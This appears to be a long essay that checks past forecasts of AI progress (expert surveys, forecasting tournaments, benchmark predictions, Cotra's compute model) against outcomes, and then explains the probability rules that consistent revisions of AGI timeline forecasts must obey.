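The milestone's failure to arrive by January 2026 is weak evidence against the shortened forecast. Metaculus users had given that outcome a 50% chance. In early 2022, when their median was October 2042, they might have given it 90%. That would make the outcome 1.8 times as probable under the older forecast as under the shortened one, and the ratio could not have exceeded 2 even if the older forecast had ruled out arrival by that date. The question also stays open until somebody demonstrates or credibly claims that one system can do all four tasks, which could happen well after AI becomes able to do them.

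We will learn even less from the surveyed researchers' 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. If HLMI hasn't arrived by the end of that year, someone who said 1% will have done only about 1.1 times better by the same measure. Forecasts of narrower milestones are more useful, and the dates for many of them have passed.

### The researchers' milestones

In the 2016 ESPAI, AI Impacts asked researchers when each of 32 tasks would become feasible for AI. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers in February 2023 and judged that AI had managed 10 of the tasks, when the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long or to come 1.5 times sooner, so as a group they judged the overall pace about right.

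The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. AI moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Levermore still credits them with some skill, because shuffling their dates among the tasks raised the Brier score to 0.31. But a forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22. Levermore's method rounded the researchers' probabilities down, so they may have had somewhat more skill than this comparison suggests.

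The 2022 round did much worse on the same tasks. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median dates from both rounds with the year he judged AI had met each milestone. The table lists the nine milestones he counted as met in his comparison with the 2022 round, and three he counted as unmet when he wrote in 2023. The last column, from a test by Grace and colleagues, shows how the average expected wait changed between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

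| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Judged met | Change in wait, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | 1.0 year shorter |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 | 0.2 years shorter |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | 2.5 years shorter |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 | 0.9 years shorter |
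| Answer factoid questions using the web | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 | 1.6 years shorter |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 | 2.3 years shorter |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | 5.0 years shorter |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 | 1.8 years shorter |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | 1.2 years shorter |
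| Fold laundry | 2021–22 | 2027 | not by 2023 | 0.7 years shorter |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | not by 2023 | 0.5 years longer |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 | 0.2 years shorter |

The 2022 median forecast was too late for all nine milestones that Alexander counted as met. AI met eight of them before the date by which respondents had given it a 10% chance. By his count, AI had already met three of the nine before the survey began. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a finished task, and so thought they had misunderstood the question. But that doesn't explain the forecasts for the five milestones that Alexander credits to ChatGPT, which was released within four months of the survey's close. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

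Alexander's explanation is that researchers choose a wait that sounds reasonable, much as forecasters of transformative AI have long tended to say it is about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for a typical milestone moved three years later, as if respondents were partly repeating "about five years" whatever the year. If so, the 2016 group was accurate partly because AI happened to arrive on the schedule that sounded reasonable at the time.

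The 2022 respondents made one set of large revisions that now looks sound. Their median date for AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, was 2027, compared with 2051 in the 2016 survey. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Olympiad is a different contest, but that result makes 2027 look far more sensible than 2051.

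### Were the 2023 dates closer?

The 2023 dates were only slightly closer to what happened. For the nine milestones that Alexander counted as met, the average expected wait fell by 1.8 years. More than a year of that drop was the time between the surveys, so the dates moved only about half a year earlier, but the 2022 medians had been nearly six years late on average. Only the changes for the two kinds of question without a simple factual answer were clearly larger than chance would explain.

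The forecast for simple Python code was one of those that improved more, moving from around 2027 in the 2022 round to around 2025 in the 2023 round, according to the combined forecasts that Grace and colleagues charted. Their 2022 date is later than Alexander's because they averaged everyone's curves, while he took the middle respondent's answer. If AI could already do this in 2021, the 2023 forecast was still four years late.

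For these nine tasks, only an answer of "zero years" could have been exactly right in 2023, and no date could have been too early. If any of the 2023 dates for other tasks were too early, they were most likely in games and robotics, where the 2016 group had already been too optimistic. That group was 90% sure that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players by 2022. It also expected AI to fold laundry as well as people by about 2022, and to beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice by 2021. Alexander counted all three as unmet in 2023. The 2022 respondents again expected AI to master Angry Birds before any other task, and the 2023 respondents hardly changed the expected wait.

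All these judgments depend on what counts as "feasible". Nobody outside the leading laboratories can observe what those laboratories could build within a year. Levermore treated a task as feasible on a given date if some developer publicly showed a system doing it within the following year. This probably makes his count too low, since laboratories may have been able to do things they never tried or never announced.

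Whether a milestone has been met also depends on its exact wording. To meet the Python milestone, a system must write clear code for an algorithm such as quicksort after seeing only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. Writing quicksort on request is much easier, because the program appears in many textbooks. In the discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of Levermore's post, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argued that AI had met neither this milestone nor the one on sorting lists, because nobody had done them in the way the questions required. Levermore had counted the sorting task as met because a new algorithm sorted up to a billion numbers about three times faster than a standard method, but the survey question was whether a system could learn to sort without being told what the solution looked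 like.

Levermore marked the history essay task as unmet in February 2023, and a reader who graded a sample from GPT-3.5 gave it a middling mark. Levermore thought GPT-4 probably did meet the standard, and OpenAI had finished building it by that February but didn't release it until March. Disputes like these could change the score for individual tasks, but the dates forecast in 2022 would still be years too late for most of the nine.

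### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a cleaner test, because its AI questions were about published scores and a medal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY is a test of understanding long passages of text.

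| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' forecasts were less accurate. Both could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, four months after Google published Minerva's result on MATH, so anyone following Steinhardt's contest already had reason to expect faster progress. As in that contest, the outcomes are not independent, but a group that gave four outcomes that occurred an average chance of one in ten misjudged something.

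The superforecasters also gave later AGI dates than the experts, which suggests that people who expect less progress on benchmarks also expect AGI later. The comparison between individuals doesn't support this link, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views of long-run risks. This is only an indirect test, since it uses beliefs about risk rather than AGI dates, and accuracy on every topic from nuclear weapons to energy rather than on AI alone.

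Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the existing trend. The no-change rule did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that never happened, but it would have done badly on AI benchmarks. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual forecast but did not beat the trend rule.

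The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also remained much more expensive than either group expected. So the errors on AI did not come from a general habit of underestimating technology, and a forecaster who adjusted for such a habit would have done worse on energy.

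### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters were much more accurate in 2025. The newsletter AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, to predict five benchmark scores and several measures of AI's effects. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so their forecasts were a good test of whether people with short timelines overestimate near-term progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

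| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
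| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% soon after the survey opened, and many respondents could take that into account. Respondents underestimated progress on Cybench by 20 points, partly because some did not extend the existing trend and partly because they thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores.

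The SWE-bench Verified result, by contrast, was seven points below the forecast. Respondents had given two sensible reasons to expect a higher score: companies trained their models hard for this test, and scores usually rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale. Respondents also expected far more public concern about AI than there was.

The respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others. Those with later dates were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's AGI dates.

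Early evidence for 2026 suggests that forecasters again slightly underestimated the pace of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The best figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its new survey. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. The best figure roughly doubled because of a single model, so it would be a mistake to expect the same gain every few weeks.

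### Which part of Cotra's model failed

It is too early to check the AGI dates from Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, but the model's inputs can be measured. The model uses "effective compute", which is the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently researchers' methods use it. Astral Codex Ten compares her assumptions with figures that John Crox compiled in 2025, largely from Epoch's data. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

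Her assumptions about spending and hardware prices were close. She more or less anticipated the huge investment in data centres, which many people would have thought unlikely in 2020. She didn't account for companies training models for longer, so her forecast growth in raw computation was somewhat too slow. Her serious error was underestimating algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets the same computation produce a better model. She assumed gains of about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%. This error accounts for roughly three quarters of the proportional gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

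Over five years, growth of 3.6 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 600, while growth of 10.7 times a year multiplies it by about 140,000. If AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, which is about the range the model covers, reaching it would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

Cotra based her estimate mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition system, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow test but could not do so for a system that nobody had built. This was reasonable, but later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones where researchers have already made most of the possible gains. Cotra had warned that she had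 spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

Cotra's critics identified different weaknesses. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the result depended too heavily on continued improvement in computer chips, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method because he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. According to a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, no such AI has appeared so far. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that Cotra had made the model overconfident by entering single values for uncertain quantities. His criticism has held up especially well, since the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now favour.

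Davidson later added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which gave a median of 2043. When Crox put the measured growth rates into that version, the median moved to 2030. Anyone who relied on these models therefore had good reason to shorten their timeline. But the new date is still a forecast. Although people can check the model's growth rates against what happened, nobody knows whether its estimate of how much computation AGI requires is even roughly correct.

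### From benchmarks to AGI dates

Underestimating benchmark progress is a serious problem for a long timeline that depended on slow progress. Cotra's model is the clearest example, since correcting one input moves its date by years. The implication for the survey respondents is less clear. If they chose their dates for both the milestones and HLMI because the dates sounded reasonable, the failure of the milestone forecasts is mainly a reason to have little confidence in their HLMI dates, which could be too late or too early.

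A forecaster can also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still put AGI decades away. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how informative they think benchmarks are about progress towards HLMI, so even perfect predictions of benchmark scores would not settle their disagreement.

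Erdil's side has a good point about what benchmarks omit. RE-Bench was designed to measure progress towards automating AI research, and by the end of 2025 the best model scored above the human expert baseline, yet AI companies still needed researchers. The benchmark's problems give quick feedback and involve few tasks at once, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and much messier work.

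Revenue is a better measure of whether AI is useful, and it grew faster than even these respondents expected. Part of their error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2024, which was probably about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling the higher figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. The revenue growth weakens the claim that models were improving on tests without becoming more useful. It does not show that they were close to replacing whole occupations, since companies will pay a great deal for a tool that makes existing staff more productive.

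Forecasters can't safely assume that AI will always beat the forecast, either. The errors were much smaller in 2025 than in 2022, and a forecaster who had raised every benchmark forecast to compensate for the earlier misses would have overshot on FrontierMath and done even worse on SWE-bench Verified.

The question about Nick Bostrom will test the tournament's forecasters more directly in 2030. If he has affirmed by then that AGI exists, the result will strongly favour the AI experts, who gave this a 9% chance, over the superforecasters, who gave it 1%. If he hasn't, the result will only slightly favour the superforecasters, because both groups thought this outcome was far more likely.

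## What rules must consistent revisions obey?

We can't yet check most of the AGI dates forecast in 2022 and 2023, but we can already check whether a forecaster's revisions are consistent with one another. Probability theory limits how forecasters should expect their own probabilities to change, regardless of when or whether AGI arrives. These limits apply to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2040, but not to the median date, which a consistent forecaster can sometimes expect to move earlier.

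### Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 40% chance, and a laboratory is about to publish a result that will be either good or disappointing. Write *H* for AGI by 2040 and *E* for a good result. If *H* happens, it happens either with *E* or without it, so its probability is the sum of two parts:

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*H* and *E*) + *P*(*H* and not *E*)

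*P*(*H*) = *P*(*H* given *E*) × *P*(*E*) + *P*(*H* given not *E*) × *P*(not *E*)

*P*(*H* given *E*) is the probability the forecaster will assign to AGI by 2040 after a good result. The second line is an average of the two forecasts they might hold next month, weighted by how likely each is. If they think a good result is 80% likely and would raise their forecast to 45%, they must drop to 20% after a disappointing one, because 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20% = 40%.

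Yudkowsky gives this derivation in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which is also his name for the result. Textbooks call it the law of total expectation. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value, so a consistent forecaster's probability for a fixed event is a martingale.

The forecaster in the example will probably move up by five points and may move down by twenty. Good news they half expected still counts when it arrives, because until then they had to allow for disappointment. But nobody can consistently plan to treat every outcome as support for the same view. Yudkowsky's example is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Courts treated both fear and calm as proof of guilt, because witches supposedly put on a bold front. Someone who moves their AGI date earlier after every impressive model, and calls every disappointing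 one a meaningless delay, makes the same mistake.

The event has to stay the same from one forecast to the next. A forecaster who is confident that AGI will come in the 2040s can consistently expect their probability for "AGI within ten years" to rise, because the ten years end later with each forecast.

### How far a small probability can rise

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance cannot also think they will probably raise it to 30% one day. The average of their possible next forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal their current 10%. Let *q* be the chance that the next forecast is 30% or more. Forecasts that high contribute at least 0.3 × *q* to the average, and the others can't reduce it because no probability is below zero. So 0.3 × *q* is at most 0.1, and *q* is at most one in three.

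The same limit applies to the chance of *ever* reaching 30%. Suppose the forecaster stops revising on reaching 30%. Stopping doesn't change the average, because the expected change from then on was zero. The average at any later date is still 10%, so at most a third of the possible paths can have stopped at 30% or above.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the general rule in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023): the chance that a probability will rise to *x* times its present value is at most 1/*x*. He was writing about the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but the rule holds for any fixed event.

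Cotra's chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% in 2020 to 35% in 2022. A consistent forecaster at 15% should see at most a 43% chance of ever reaching 35%, so the rise gives little reason to suspect her of inconsistency, even before allowing for her lower bar for "transformative". The Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI by January 2026 rose more sharply. If it was 10% in early 2022, it had grown fivefold by the following spring, and a single consistent forecaster would have given that rise at most a 20% chance. That limit doesn't strictly apply to Metaculus, though, because its crowd gained hundreds of members.

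The limit is strictest for people who give very low numbers. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. Anyone who meant that figure literally should have been at least 90% sure of never raising it to 10%. Carlsmith gives the example of the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should give at most a one in ten thousand chance of ever seeing evidence that justifies raising it to 0.2%.

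There is no equivalent limit on how often a small probability can halve. A forecaster at 10% might have a 60% chance of dropping to 5% and a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%, and the average would still be 10%. For a high probability, the limit applies to the chance that the event won't happen. Someone who is 99% sure of AGI by 2060 sees a 1% chance that it won't arrive by then, and should think it at most 10% likely that this 1% will ever grow to 10%.

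### Should forecasters "update all the way"?

Many forecasters shortened their AI timelines in 2022 and again in 2023. Some people concluded that these forecasters were revising too slowly. They argued that if you expect to hold a shorter timeline next year, you already believe the evidence will point that way, so you should adopt the shorter timeline now. Carlsmith quotes a tweet by Connor Leahy, who campaigns on AI risk, telling people to "just update all the way, bro". Carlsmith adds in a footnote that some of Yudkowsky's public comments suggest the same view, although Yudkowsky's original derivation doesn't.

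The argument holds for averages. A forecaster who expects their probability for AGI by 2040 to be higher next year, on average across possible outcomes, should raise it today. But people usually notice that their probability will *probably* be higher next year, which is compatible with an average change of zero. Carlsmith imagines someone about to open the newspaper who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election. They are also 99% sure that their confidence is about to rise, but it will rise by one point if they are right and fall by 99 if they are wrong.

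*Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a blog post by tailcalled, shows how this can produce a long, steady trend. In its example, either AI causes a catastrophe or somebody finds a way to prevent one, at some unpredictable time. The forecast probability of catastrophe rises slightly each month without a solution, and would fall sharply if someone found one.

AGI timelines can have the same structure. Say a forecaster believes AGI will arrive at the end of ten years unless researchers first hit an obstacle that delays it for decades, and gives such an obstacle a 5% chance of appearing each year. The chance of AGI on schedule starts at 0.95 to the power 10, or 60%. After one year without an obstacle it is 63%, after three years 70%, after five years 77%, and after nine years 95%. There is a 60% chance that the forecaster will raise the figure ten years in a row, and none of those revisions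 is late. An observer who saw the first three increases and told the forecaster to go straight to 100% would be wrong, because an obstacle still has a 30% chance of appearing.

Lopsided paths like this are common. A forecast of 90% can rise by at most 10 percentage points but can fall by up to 90, so frequent small rises have to balance rare large falls. Forecasts for most questions of the form "will it happen by this date?" drift down instead, because each uneventful month uses up some of the time available. Carlsmith, who credits discussions with Greg Lewis and Abram Demski on this point, thinks people should usually expect to move towards whatever they already believe is more likely. If you think a candidate will win the election, you probably also think they will win next week's debate, and that win will make you more confident.

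A forecaster who thinks AGI by 2040 is unlikely should usually expect to find it less likely as the years pass. If they instead expect to find it more likely, their stated probability may be too low.

But there are exceptions, and Carlsmith gives an example from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. You are in a boat, and you are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will tell you so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, which would raise your chance of dying to 10%. So you will probably become more worried about an unlikely death, but only by two percentage points. The missing sign would not explain a rise to 50%.

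Hindsight makes trends in forecasts look more suspicious than they are. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives an example where a hypothesis starts at 50%. The evidence will on average raise its probability to 60% if it is true and lower it to 40% if it is false. These average to 50%, but only someone who doesn't know the answer would average them. If AGI arrives in 2031, people will see that even the best forecasters kept shortening their timelines in the 2020s. They may conclude that those forecasters should have jumped to 2031 immediately, but the same forecasters would have lengthened their timelines in a world where AGI was far off.

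The advice to update all the way is sometimes correct. Tailcalled describes a person whose doubts rest on one specific obstacle. If that obstacle disappears, the person should drop those doubts at once rather than gradually. One commenter on the post had moved from a median of about 2050 to somewhere between 2030 and 2035, and described Minerva's mathematics results as more or less the last "trip wire" to go off. The same person had earlier given a 30% chance that language models would stop improving with size. A particular result could settle each of these doubts, and a large revision made sense once it had.

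Even when a steady trend reveals an error, the remedy may be to move back toward the earlier estimate. Another commenter imagines hearing one person after another announce a new belief without explaining why. Each announcement is a reason to move slightly toward that belief. But if everyone is relying on the same evidence, a listener who moves by the full amount each time counts that evidence repeatedly and overshoots. This is the information cascade that Alexander worried about on Metaculus in April 2022. Someone in such a cascade would see their timeline shorten month after month, and extrapolating the trend would make the error worse.

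### Being surprised by what you expected

Carlsmith does think that many people revise too slowly, but he attributes this less to trends than to people accepting a forecast that part of them doesn't believe. He had followed the research on scaling and expected language models to improve fast, so by his own account, his explicit beliefs gave him no reason to be very surprised by the models of 2022 and 2023. But part of him had never believed his forecast, and when he first used one of the models, he felt a jolt, as if something he had only been told about had turned out to be real.

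He illustrates the problem with an imagined future model. Suppose you are 80% sure that it will be frighteningly capable. You would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so your probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But the model is a long way off and hard to picture, so when you imagine it arriving you feel only mildly alarmed and guess 20% instead of 50%, which gives an overall probability of 18%. When the model arrives as expected, you jump from 18% to 50%.

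In principle, somebody could make money from this. They could get you to agree now to sell them a ticket for $30 if the model turns out to be frighteningly capable. The ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe (leaving aside the difficulty of collecting). You expect the ticket to be worth $20 to you if the model is that capable, so the price seems good. Once you have seen the model, you think the ticket is worth $50, but you still have to sell it for $30.

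The same thing can happen with an AGI date. A forecaster might have been 80% sure in 2021 that a fluent, general-purpose chatbot would exist within two years, and said that it wouldn't change their timeline much. If they then used ChatGPT and took ten years off their median, either they had misjudged how much such a chatbot should matter, or they overreacted to ChatGPT, or both.

Carlsmith found an error of this kind in his own work, and he didn't need a new AI model to come out to notice it. In a 2021 report he gave a 65% chance that AI systems with advanced abilities and goals of their own would exist by 2070, and a 5% chance of catastrophe by that year. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems did exist, so he would then be about 92% confident of surviving them. On reflection, he expected to feel much less safe than that, and he soon more than doubled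 his estimate of catastrophe.

The later, stronger reaction isn't obviously the right one. Someone afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand to match. Carlsmith calls this a judgment call. He generally trusts his future self, who will have more data, but adds that anyone who does so should also be ready to defer to a future self who turns out to be calmer. He remembers a 2018 conversation in which someone worried about AI broke the rule as clearly as the witch trials did, by saying they would accept evidence from experience as a reason for concern but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort.

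Carlsmith also warns against using consistency as a reason to stick with a bad forecast. Suppose a person said 1% last year and now thinks 30% is right. By the 1/*x* limit, they should have been about 97% sure last year that their forecast would never reach 30%. But they may have chosen last year's number carelessly, without considering what future evidence would show. In that case they should say "oops" and move to 30%, even if they are tempted to settle on 5% to avoid looking foolish.

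The derivation also assumes that the forecaster has already worked out everything that follows from what they know. Nobody does this, including Cotra. Her earlier forecasts hadn't included a probability that she would correct her report's estimate of computing costs. Forecasters can still ask whether they expect more thinking to move their forecast in one direction. If they do, they have a reason to move it that way now.

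### Why the median obeys no such rule

A median date is not a martingale, even if the forecaster is consistent. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, with probability 0.4, current methods are enough and AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2030 to 2040. With probability 0.6, it needs something new and is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2050 to 2090. The probability that AGI has arrived reaches 40% by 2040, then rises by 1.5 percentage points a year from 2050, so it reaches 50% at about 2056.7, which is the median.

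Next year, researchers will run a test that has a 2/3 chance of succeeding if current methods are enough and a 1/3 chance if they aren't. The forecaster starts with odds of 40 to 60 that current methods are enough, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test's result if current methods are enough divided by its probability if they aren't. For a success, the ratio is two, so the odds double to 80 to 60, or 57%. For a failure, it is one half, so the odds fall to 20 to 60, or 25%. The overall probability of a success is 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/3, or about 47%.

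| Number the forecaster might report | Before the test | After a success (47%) | After a failure (53%) | Expected value after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2040 | 40% | 57% | 25% | 40% |
| Mean date | 2056.0 | 2050.0 | 2061.3 | 2056.0 |
| Median date | 2056.7 | 2038.8 | 2063.3 | 2051.9 |

The first two rows have the same average after the test as before it, as they must, but the median does not. Before the test, this forecaster expects the result to move their median nearly five years earlier on average, and there is no mistake in expecting this.

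They also can't correct for the expected shift by announcing 2051.9 now. They give only about a 43% chance to AGI by then, so it isn't their median, and an observer who demanded that they announce it would be asking them to misreport their beliefs. In this example, the median has a 53% chance of moving later, even though the average change is towards an earlier date.

The expected shift can also go the other way. If the forecaster starts with the two probabilities swapped, so that current methods are 60% likely to be enough, the median is about 2038.3. A success would move it to 2036.7 and a failure would move it to 2055. The expected new median is about 2045.2, nearly seven years later than the old one. Medians have no general tendency to move earlier or later, and the direction of the expected shift depends on how the forecaster has spread the probability.

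The median moves so far because the forecaster gives no probability to the 2040s, so it jumps across that gap once the earlier possibility passes 50%. A likelihood ratio of two is fairly weak evidence, about as strong as seeing a coin land heads when you were unsure whether it was fair or had heads on both sides. Here it moved the median by 18 years but the mean by only six. The mean is less sensitive to such gaps, but it is undefined for anyone who allows for AGI never arriving.

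Real forecasts aren't split so neatly, but they can behave similarly. The ESPAI's 13-year revision to the HLMI date raised the probability of HLMI by 2060 from 50% to roughly 60%. If a single person had made that revision, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would have been enough to justify it. Cotra's median moved only ten years, but the rise in her probability for 2036 requires a ratio of about three. Ranking these revisions by how many years the median moved would therefore misidentify which one required stronger evidence.

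### How much movement to expect

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a second rule for how much a forecast should move back and forth, which the martingale rule does not specify. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a consistent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

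The proof takes only a few lines. Let *p* be today's probability and *p*′ tomorrow's, and write E for an average over what might happen. By the martingale rule, E(*p*′) = *p*. Expanding the square of the change gives

E[(*p*′ − *p*)²] = E(*p*′²) − 2*p* × E(*p*′) + *p*² = E(*p*′²) − *p*²

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

*p*(1 − *p*) − E[*p*′(1 − *p*′)] = *p* − *p*² − *p* + E(*p*′²) = E(*p*′²) − *p*²

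The two are equal. Adding up the steps extends this result to any number of revisions. If the forecaster eventually learns the answer, uncertainty ends at zero, so the total expected movement equals the initial uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*).

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and a forecast of the chance that both will be heads. The forecast begins at 25%. If the first coin is tails, it drops to zero and stays there, so the movement is 0.25², or 1/16. If the first coin is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

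An observer can use the rule to check forecasters without knowing anything about the subject. A question that starts at 50% should produce an average movement of 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a consistent forecaster has less than a 5% chance of moving more than about 2.07 on such a question, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.3. Each move between 25% and 75% adds 0.25, so a forecaster who makes nine of them before the answer is known is almost certainly overreacting.

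Too little movement is much harder to detect in a single forecast. The forecaster who was waiting for an obstacle started at 60%, which implies an expected movement of 0.24. If no obstacle appears, their ten small increases produce less than 0.02 of movement. The expected figure is higher because it includes the other possible paths, where the forecast suddenly drops to zero. An observer who sees only the smooth climb cannot tell this forecaster from a sluggish one, so showing that someone moves too little requires forecasts on many questions.

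In Augenblick and Rabin's model, people who overreact to news change their beliefs more than their gain in certainty justifies, and people who underreact change them less. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, so the same forecaster may make both errors.

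A single revision can't break the rule, because some evidence makes an outcome harder to predict. When Cotra went from 15% to 35%, she moved towards 50%, so her uncertainty rose from about 0.13 to 0.23 even as she added 0.04 of movement. But a forecaster who keeps revising a forecast for years without getting closer to 0% or 100% has probably been reacting to noise.

This helps little when the record contains only dates. A version of the rule applies to the mean date, with the forecaster's variance in place of *p*(1 − *p*), but an observer has to know that variance to use it. Augenblick and Rabin show that without it, any sequence of means could come from a consistent forecaster. For example, someone whose mean date keeps jumping between 2040 and 2060 might give a tiny chance to dates many thousands of years away, which would make the variance so large that twenty years is a small move. To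 judge whether a forecaster revises too much, an observer needs their probabilities for a fixed date.

### Should a forecast change every week?

In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa uses the same arithmetic to argue that forecasters should expect many small revisions. He considers a probability that starts at 50% and moves up or down by one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. Each step adds 0.01², or 0.0001, to the movement. The total has to average 0.25, so it takes an average of 2,500 steps to reach 0% or 100%. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is nearly five steps a week. Kwa is writing about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but the calculation would be the same for a 50% chance of AGI by 2036.

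The identity fixes the expected total movement but not the size of each step. It therefore confirms the 2,500 only for a forecaster who always moves by exactly one point. A ten-point step adds a hundred times as much movement, so 25 of them would be enough. A single jump from 50% to certainty accounts for the whole 0.25.

A commenter named Lawrence made this objection with a counterexample. Suppose there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, and no evidence either way until it happens. In a typical week the forecaster lowers the probability by about a tenth of a percentage point. The probability changes by more than one point in a week only if the catastrophe occurs, so the expected number of weeks with such a change is one half. Kwa's forecaster makes thousands of changes that large, but the two forecasters are equally consistent.

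The average number of steps can mislead as well. Starting at 1%, Kwa's process takes 99 steps on average, but half the time it drops to zero on the first step and ends. A few very long sequences account for most of the average.

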